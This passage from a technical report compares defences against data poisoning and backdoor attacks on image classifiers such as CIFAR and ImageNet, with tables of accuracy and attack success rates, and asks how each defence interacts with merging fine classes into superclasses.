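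The first pattern is probably more common. About a third of an ordinary network's errors on CIFAR-100 stay inside the right superclass, and the rest are spread across the other 19, so the correct superclass will usually gain more votes than any other superclass. This is a guess, because Levine and Feizi did not merge any classes.

The guarantee lowers accuracy because each model learns from so little data. Levine and Feizi also tested a version for attacks that change only labels, in which every model can use features learned from all the images without labels but is trained on only its own part's labels. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with all ten classes. The last column is the largest attack for which at least half the test images were guaranteed to be classified correctly.

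| Version | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Attack tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 50 | 70.16% | 9 additions or removals |
| Any change | 250 | 55.65% | 5 additions or removals |
| Labels only | 50 | 90.89% | 25 changed labels |
| Labels only | 250 | 90.33% | 124 changed labels |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 89.02% | 392 changed labels |

Using more models allows a larger lead but makes each model less accurate. In the general version, the average accuracy of a single model fell from 56.39% with 50 models to 35.17% with 250, which cancelled the benefit. In the label-only version, it fell only from 89.06% to 86.25%. An owner who trusts the images but not the labels can therefore get a substantial guarantee without giving up any classes.

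Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, suggest estimating how many models an owner can use by dividing the dataset's size by the number of examples the task requires, which is N/n again. Merging might then allow more models. With CIFAR-100 in 50 parts, each model has about ten images of every fine class. With 250 parts, each has about ten images of every superclass, and the largest possible bound rises from 25 to 125. But only about two of those ten large carnivores are leopards. If a model needs leopards in its training data to classify them correctly, the extra models will vote poorly on the images under attack.

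One way to lower n while keeping the fine labels is stronger data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. When Wang and colleagues used it, the individual models reached similar accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10, and with a quarter to a third as much on a dataset of German traffic signs. With more models voting, the defence could tolerate attacks roughly twice as large on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as large on the traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

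Using many networks need not take a prohibitive amount of computing either. Wang and Feizi made each network narrower as the number of networks grew. Training 16 networks on 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized network. Classifying 50,000 images took longer with the 16 networks, 78 seconds instead of 14.

### Some images are much easier to poison

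The conjecture applies to one test image at a time, and experiments confirm that some images are much easier to attack than others. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tested clean-label attacks on single CIFAR-10 images. With 1% of the training set altered, attacks on 100 images of planes succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. The attack worked in all eight trials for 58.67% of the pairs of image and wrong class, but in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44% of the pairs.

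The paper predicts these differences by scoring each image on how often 100 networks trained on clean data classify it correctly over the whole course of training. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time for the 50 planes with the highest scores and 93.83% for the 50 with the lowest. A network's final confidence was a poor substitute for this score. In one test, images with lower scores were easier to poison even though the finished network classified them with almost total confidence.

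Adding more poison did not make up for a difficult target. For ten images with high scores, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%. For ten images with low scores, a poisoned share of 0.1% was enough for a 70.0% success rate. The samples are small, but they suggest that the choice of target can matter more than a fivefold change in the amount of poison.

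The choice of wrong class also matters. For pictures of ships, the success rate ranged from 67% for the hardest wrong class to 93% for the easiest. The paper estimates difficulty by measuring how far a clean network's parameters must move in a single training step before it gives the wrong answer. This estimate usually ranked the hardest and easiest classes correctly, but reversed them for horses.

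An owner with trusted data could use the first measure to see which images merging might protect. They would train several networks on the fine labels, then score each image by how often the networks predict its superclass correctly, rather than its fine class. Merging would give a much higher score to a leopard that the networks keep confusing with a lion, but not to one they confuse with a rabbit. Whether this increase makes an image harder to poison is untested.

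The measure is also only a rough predictor of an attack's success. Among 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with the success rate was −0.144 for one attack and −0.511 for another. It failed on TinyImageNet, where one attack succeeded more often on high-scoring images (65.6%) than on low-scoring ones (25.0%). The paper attributes this to the small number of training images, 500 per class, which is also the number in CIFAR-100.

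## Which other defences keep wrong labels out, and do they combine with merging?

Merging makes some false labels harmless without finding them. Most other defences try to find the poisoned images or train the model in a way that depends less on the labels, so they can keep every fine class. Researchers have tested them mostly against backdoors and mostly on CIFAR-10. Unless stated otherwise, the attack success rates below are for test images that carry a trigger.

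### Checking a label against similar images

A leopard labelled "rabbit" still looks like a leopard, so the most similar images in the dataset will mostly carry the label "leopard". Deep k-NN, an early defence, uses this to find suspicious labels:

1. Run every training image through a network and record its internal features.
2. For each image, find the k images with the most similar features.
3. Delete the image if its label is not the most common one among those k.

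*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) tested Deep k-NN against a clean-label attack on fine-tuned networks. The defence could stop the attack completely, but it had to delete 5% of the training data to remove poison that made up 1%, so four out of five deleted images were clean. It also needed a k large enough that poisoned images could not form a majority in any neighbourhood. If they outnumber the images of the source class, they can win the vote, and many of them stay in the dataset. The defence also works less well when the attacker's object belongs to no listed class, because the poisoned images then have no single class of correctly labelled images nearby to outvote them.

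Deep k-NN usually takes its features from a network trained on the suspect labels, which Dey and Islam found to be its main weakness. They tested the neighbour check on the label-only backdoor from dogs to cats, changing only the source of the features. With features from the poisoned network, the check had an AUC of 0.546, hardly better than chance. With features from DINOv2, a public network trained on images without labels, the AUC was 0.967. The same network design as the poisoned one, trained on clean labels, reached 0.995, so the design was not at fault. The poisoned network had learned to fit the false labels, so its features no longer exposed them.

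Dey and Islam's most effective audit compares each image with the average of each class instead of its neighbours:

1. Run every image through DINOv2 to get its features zᵢ.
2. Average the features of all images with the same label. Leave out the 20% furthest from that average and calculate it again, which gives a prototype μ for the class.
3. Score each image by how much better another class fits than its given label y′:

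score(i) = max over c of (zᵢ · μ_c) − zᵢ · μ_y′

4. Delete the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 after retraining. A network trained on clean labels had an accuracy of 92.57%. SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues recommend against their own attack, uses the poisoned network's features to look for unusual images within each class.

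| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer | Neighbour check on DINOv2 features | 2,981 | 91.99% | 8.6% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype audit | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat | Neighbour check on DINOv2 features | 2,728 | 90.51% | 53.6% |
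| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype audit | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

The prototype audit gave the best accuracy and the lowest attack success rate on both pairs. It is also faster than SPECTRE, which needs a fully trained network before it can start. Including the final training run, the audit took 1.08 times as long as training once, and SPECTRE took twice as long as training once.

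An attacker who knows about the audit can choose false labels that pass it. In one such test on dogs and cats, the prototype audit found only 1.4% of the false labels, while the neighbour check found 58.5%. But the choice of audit made little difference to the retrained network. When each audit deleted 5% of the data, the attack succeeded about 22% of the time after the neighbour check and 24% after the prototype audit. Without any audit, the rate was only 4 to 5 points higher. The unrestricted attack succeeded 94.67% of the time, so limiting it to labels that pass the audit weakened it a great deal.

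These results may depend on DINOv2 having been trained on many photographs like those in CIFAR-10. Dey and Islam did not test on medical scans or satellite images, where DINOv2's features may be less useful.

### Dropping isolated training examples

The audits above look for labels that don't fit their images, but in a clean-label attack the labels look right. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) therefore looks at how each example affects training. An example's gradient is the direction in which it would move the network's parameters. To make a network misclassify one particular leopard as a rabbit, the poisoned images together need to move the parameters in roughly the direction that leopard would if it were labelled "rabbit".

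Yang and colleagues use the term "effective poisons" for the poisoned images that an attack needs to succeed. Only about 8% of 500 poisoned images were effective against a network trained from scratch. The share was about 90% when the owner trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, because the attacker then has far fewer parameters to match.

During training, the gradient of an effective poison moves away from those of its own class. It also differs from those of the other effective poisons, because each one started from a different photograph. The defence, called EPIC, removes examples that become isolated in this way:

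1. Train normally for a few epochs.
2. Within each class, choose a set of medoids, which are real examples picked so that every other example's gradient is close to at least one of them.
3. Assign every example to the nearest medoid in its class.
4. Drop each medoid that has no other example assigned to it, then continue training and repeat the process.

EPIC needs no trusted images. Yang and colleagues report that it ran 6.9 times faster than the strongest earlier defence, with similarly high accuracy and a similarly low attack success rate. Simpler filters, which dropped the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, removed more clean images than EPIC did and left effective poisons behind.

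EPIC suits attacks that use a few carefully altered images, all aimed at the same test image. It would probably be less effective against plain false labels on a whole class. Fifty leopard images labelled "rabbit" resemble each other, so their gradients may form a cluster, which EPIC would keep.

### Learning the features first and the labels later

A network can learn useful features before it sees any labels, for instance by learning to recognise two altered copies of a photograph as the same picture. This is called self-supervised learning. Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, use it in a defence called GSSD:

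1. Train a network on the images alone.
2. For each label, fit a model that estimates how typical an image's features are of that label.
3. Look for the attacker's target class. If some of its images really belong to other classes, its model will rate many outside images as fairly typical.
4. For each image in that class, divide its typicality under the given label by its highest typicality under any other label. Use the result to sort the images into clean, poisoned and uncertain, and set the uncertain ones aside.
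5. Train a classifier on the clean images. Then give each poisoned image the label that fits it best, and fine-tune the classifier on those.

Step 3 also includes a second test, for altered images that resemble no class at all.

On CIFAR-10, GSSD averaged 92.6% accuracy and a 0.48% attack success rate over seven attacks. Relabelling was essential against some of these attacks. With BadNets, training only on the images judged clean left a success rate of 95.92%, because a few poisoned images remained among them. Fine-tuning on the relabelled images lowered it to 0.14%, because the trigger then appeared on images with many different labels, which broke its link with the target class.

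GSSD assumes the attacker has a single target class, and it fails if step 3 misses that class. Sabolić and colleagues saw this happen with an attack that needs very little poison.

VIBE, which Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025), in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, introduced a year later, has no such step. It treats the true label c of every image as unknown and splits the probability of the given label y′ into two parts:

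P( y′ | x ) = Σ P( y′ | c, x ) · P( c | x ), summed over all classes c

The first factor describes how true labels turn into given ones, including the attacker's changes. The second is the clean classifier that the owner wants. Training has three steps:

1. Train the features on the images alone.
2. Estimate the true label of each training image from its content and its given label together, while keeping the classes in plausible proportions.
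3. Train both factors on these estimates for 1,000 iterations, then return to step 2. The full run has 30,000 iterations.

The estimates matched 99% of the clean labels on CIFAR-10 and 95% on CIFAR-100. VIBE's main version averaged 94.3% accuracy and a 3.2% attack success rate over eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The success rate was 0.6% for a trigger designed to pull an image's features towards the target class.

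The 2025 paper does not compare VIBE with GSSD, but both papers tested six of the same attacks on CIFAR-10 at the same poisoning rates. Over those six, VIBE, the newer method, averages higher accuracy than GSSD (94.2% against 92.6%) but also a higher attack success rate (4.1% against 0.5%). VIBE also works when every class is a target, a case GSSD does not cover, and held the success rate there to 1.2%.

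Pretrained features make a large difference on CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over four attacks with all 100 classes kept.

| Method | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, trained from scratch | 72.7% | 98.7% |
| VIBE, trained from scratch | 73.9% | 0.5% |
| CLIP, using only the class names | 74.1% | 0.4% |
| Ordinary linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 60.6% | 57.7% |
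| VIBE on DINOv2 features | 92.3% | 0.0% |

Good features are not enough if the owner trusts the labels, as the linear classifier shows. With VIBE, the same features gave 92.3% accuracy. By Deng and colleagues' measure, that is about 6.1 bits of correct information per image, while even a perfect classifier for the 20 superclasses would give only 4.3. An owner who can use such features therefore has a strong reason to try this kind of defence before merging. The pretrained network has to come from a trusted source, though, since an attacker could have poisoned it too.

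The evidence is weaker for attacks on many classes at once. On ImageNet, VIBE held two versions of a universal backdoor to a 0.1% success rate, but so did the ordinary linear classifier. The attack evidently doesn't work well against DINOv2 features, whatever the defence.

### Checking labels with a vision-language model

CLIP, which learned from captioned images, can classify an image by comparing it with the written names of the classes. In the table above, it used none of the training labels, so wrong labels could not affect it. However, it was less accurate on ImageNet, classifying 69.0% of images correctly, compared with 83.0% for VIBE on DINOv2 features.

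An owner could also use CLIP to check the labels instead of replacing them, by flagging every image where its prediction differs from the given label. At 74.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100, it would wrongly flag about a quarter of the correctly labelled images. Comparing only the superclasses would reduce these false alarms, because CLIP would no longer have to tell a leopard from a lion. This coarser check would miss wrong labels within a superclass, but merging corrects those, so the two combine well.

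### Training around a few trusted images

An owner who can check a few images by hand has another option. Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, describe a defence called PGRL that needs ten trusted images per class:

1. Train a network for five epochs on the trusted images alone.
2. Average the features of each class's trusted images to get its prototype.
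3. Assign every training image to a class by its similarity to the prototypes, while keeping the classes roughly equal in size. Train only on images whose given label matches the assigned class.
4. Every five epochs, compare each image with the trusted images that have the same label. Give it a weight from −1 to 1, with lower weights for images that are further away. A negative weight makes the network unlearn that image.

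Without the rule about class sizes in step 3, the poorly trained early network tended to assign every image to the same class. In one test, accuracy then fell from 92% to 16%, and the attack success rate rose from 1% to 99%.

Guo and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10, with 0.3% or 5% of the data poisoned. Accuracy stayed above 91% and the attack success rate below 2% in every test. The two filters work against different attacks. Matching labels to prototypes caught at most 5% of the poison in an ordinary trigger attack, because the network learned the trigger too early. Weighting by distance caught only 7% when 0.3% of the data was poisoned and the attack also put the trigger on correctly labelled images as camouflage. Used together, the filters caught at least 86% of the poison in every test. On ImageNet, PGRL lowered the success rate of a trigger attack from 97% to 1%. Its accuracy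 was 66%, compared with 67% for normal training.

Guo and colleagues also designed an attack on PGRL, assuming the attacker knows the method, the training data and the network's architecture. The attack leaves the labels correct and trains a generator to produce a trigger that brings images close to the target class in the network's features. It succeeded 66% of the time with 5% of the data poisoned, but the same trigger worked 64% of the time on a PGRL network trained without poison. Almost all of its effect therefore came from altering images at test time, which cleaning the training data cannot prevent. The experiment doesn't show whether a different adaptive attack could get its poison past PGRL.

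### Guarantees from added noise

Deep Partition Aggregation and randomised smoothing each have a proof that a given amount of poison cannot succeed, which the defences in this section so far lack. In randomised smoothing, the owner makes many copies of the training set, adds different random noise to the images in each copy, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. If the attacker's pixel changes are small compared with the noise, the noisy copies look nearly the same with or without those changes, so a clear majority cannot change. Running a denoising network over the noisy images before training can recover some accuracy without weakening the guarantee, because the denoiser sees only the noisy versions.

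Yang and colleagues point out that robust training methods such as smoothing often lower accuracy considerably, and Sabolić and colleagues say that the assumptions behind certified defences rarely hold in practice. Smoothing's basic guarantee also covers only small changes to pixels, so a leopard labelled "rabbit" keeps its false label however much noise the owner adds. Merging could fill part of this gap by correcting false labels within a group, while smoothing deals with the pixel changes.

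### Cleaning before merging

Label audits combine well with merging because the two defences have trouble with different attacks. Dey and Islam counted the false labels that would pass a neighbour check. The most common were dogs labelled as cats, followed by trucks as cars (83), cats as dogs (82) and cars as trucks (72). Merging the classes into animals and vehicles would correct all four kinds of false label.

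Dey and Islam attacked three of these pairs, and the prototype audit left each attack with a success rate of about 24%. The audit almost completely stopped the truck-to-deer attack, whereas merging would leave at least two-thirds of those false labels wrong. There is good reason to expect an audit and merging to do better together than either does alone, but nobody seems to have tested the combination, and the truck-to-deer result is the only one for a pair with a count of zero.

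The order matters, as the table illustrates with two invented images that have 20 neighbours each. The check flags an image if fewer than half of its neighbours share its label.

| Image and label | Labels of the 20 neighbours | Check on fine labels | Check on merged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, labelled "cat" | 9 cat, 8 dog, 3 frog | Flagged (9 agree) | Kept (20 agree) |
| Bird, labelled "airplane" | 8 bird, 7 airplane, 5 ship | Flagged (7 agree) | Kept (12 agree) |

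Checking after merging avoids the false alarm about the cat, but it misses the bird because the ships now count towards the false label "vehicle". An owner can get both images right by checking the fine labels and deleting an image only if the most common label among its neighbours belongs to another superclass. This keeps the cat, whose neighbours are mostly labelled "cat", and deletes the bird, whose neighbours are mostly labelled "bird".

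The same rule works for the prototype audit, with the best-fitting prototype in place of the most common label. A leopard labelled "lion" would then stay in the training set, since merging corrects its label. The owner would therefore lose fewer useful images. The attacker could respond by spreading false labels over several classes in a group, so that no single correct label is the most common nearby. Running the check at both levels would help, but it would delete more clean images.

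VIBE and PGRL should also work better on the fine labels, because both represent a class by a single direction or average in feature space, which describes a mixed superclass poorly. The owner can run VIBE with 100 classes and then merge its estimated labels, so mistaking a leopard for a lion does no harm because both belong to the same superclass. The owner can also keep the fine-class network and sum its probabilities within each superclass, which is safer once the labels have been cleaned.

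An owner who merges CIFAR-100's classes before using PGRL needs only 200 trusted images instead of 1,000, but each superclass would then have just two images of each fine class. Keeping one prototype per fine class and looking up its superclass avoids most of the problem, although prototypes based on two images are less reliable. An owner who merges only some classes must also change the rule about equal class sizes. Guo and colleagues suggest using the observed label frequencies when classes are very unequal.

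EPIC may need an adjustment too, because a merged class has five times as many images and needs more medoids to represent them. EPIC drops only medoids, and an isolated poison is less likely to become one if there are too few.

### Detectors that merging can confuse

Some detectors look for odd patterns within a class and ignore what each image shows. Activation clustering records the poisoned network's features for all images with one label, then uses those features to split the images into two clusters. If the class contains poison, one cluster should consist mostly of poisoned images.

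After merging, the correctly labelled images in a class form several clusters, so splitting "large carnivores" in two might separate bears from cats rather than wrong labels from correct ones. Dey and Islam saw a similar problem without merging any classes. When they split the images labelled "cat" using DINOv2 features, the clusters held 47.7% and 52.3% of the images and did not separate out the mislabelled dogs. The method did much better on the poisoned network's features (AUC 0.903, compared with 0.122 for DINOv2) because that network had learned the attack.

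Merging does not necessarily defeat activation clustering. Training on merged labels does little to make a network separate leopards from lions, so the poisoned images may still form the most distinct cluster. With or without merging, though, the method discards many clean images. To catch 90% of the false labels, it had to delete 8,630 clean images in the truck-to-deer attack and 23,617 in the dog-to-cat attack.

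Other detectors look for one unusual class among many. Neural Cleanse, for example, reconstructs a possible trigger for every class and flags a class whose trigger is much smaller than the rest. If merging leaves 20 superclasses, each trigger can still be compared with 19 others, but if it leaves only two, both trigger sizes are equally far from their median and neither can stand out. An owner who merges CIFAR-10 into animals and vehicles therefore can't use this comparison on the merged network.

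GSSD also has to pick out a suspicious class, but it compares each class with a fixed threshold, so broad classes could cause false alarms. A model of "large carnivores" might rate many foxes as typical even without any poison, since foxes look like wolves. The owner would have to set a new threshold or run GSSD on the fine labels first.

The simplest solution for all these detectors is to train a temporary network on the fine labels, look for poison, and then merge the classes, which requires an extra training run. None of the papers tested these methods with merging, so the entries on merging in the table below are inferences from how each method works.

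| Defence | What it needs | What it keeps | What it may miss | How merging affects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label audit with neighbours or prototypes | Pretrained features that suit the images | All fine classes, but deletes some clean images | False labels between similar classes, and labels chosen to pass the audit | Helps with similar classes in one group, if the audit comes first |
| EPIC | Gradients during training | All fine classes, with slightly lower accuracy | Large groups of similar images with the same false label | Larger classes need more medoids |
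| GSSD | Features learned without labels, and a single target class | All fine classes | Attacks with many targets or very little poison | Broad classes make the target class harder to find |
| VIBE | Features learned without labels | All fine classes and all labelled images, apart from suspected clean-label poison | Some camouflaged and clean-label triggers, with success rates of 6–9% | Little, if the owner merges its estimated labels afterwards |
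| PGRL | Ten trusted images per class | All fine classes | Triggers that also work on clean networks | Needs a prototype for each fine class |
| Randomised smoothing | Many training runs on noisy images | All fine classes, often with lower accuracy | False labels and large changes to pixels | Corrects false labels within a group |
| Activation clustering | A network trained on the poisoned data | All fine classes, but may delete many clean images | Poison that forms no separate cluster | Adds honest clusters to each class |
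| Neural Cleanse | A trained network and several classes to compare | The whole training set | Attacks that leave no class looking unusual | Leaves fewer classes to compare, and fails with two |
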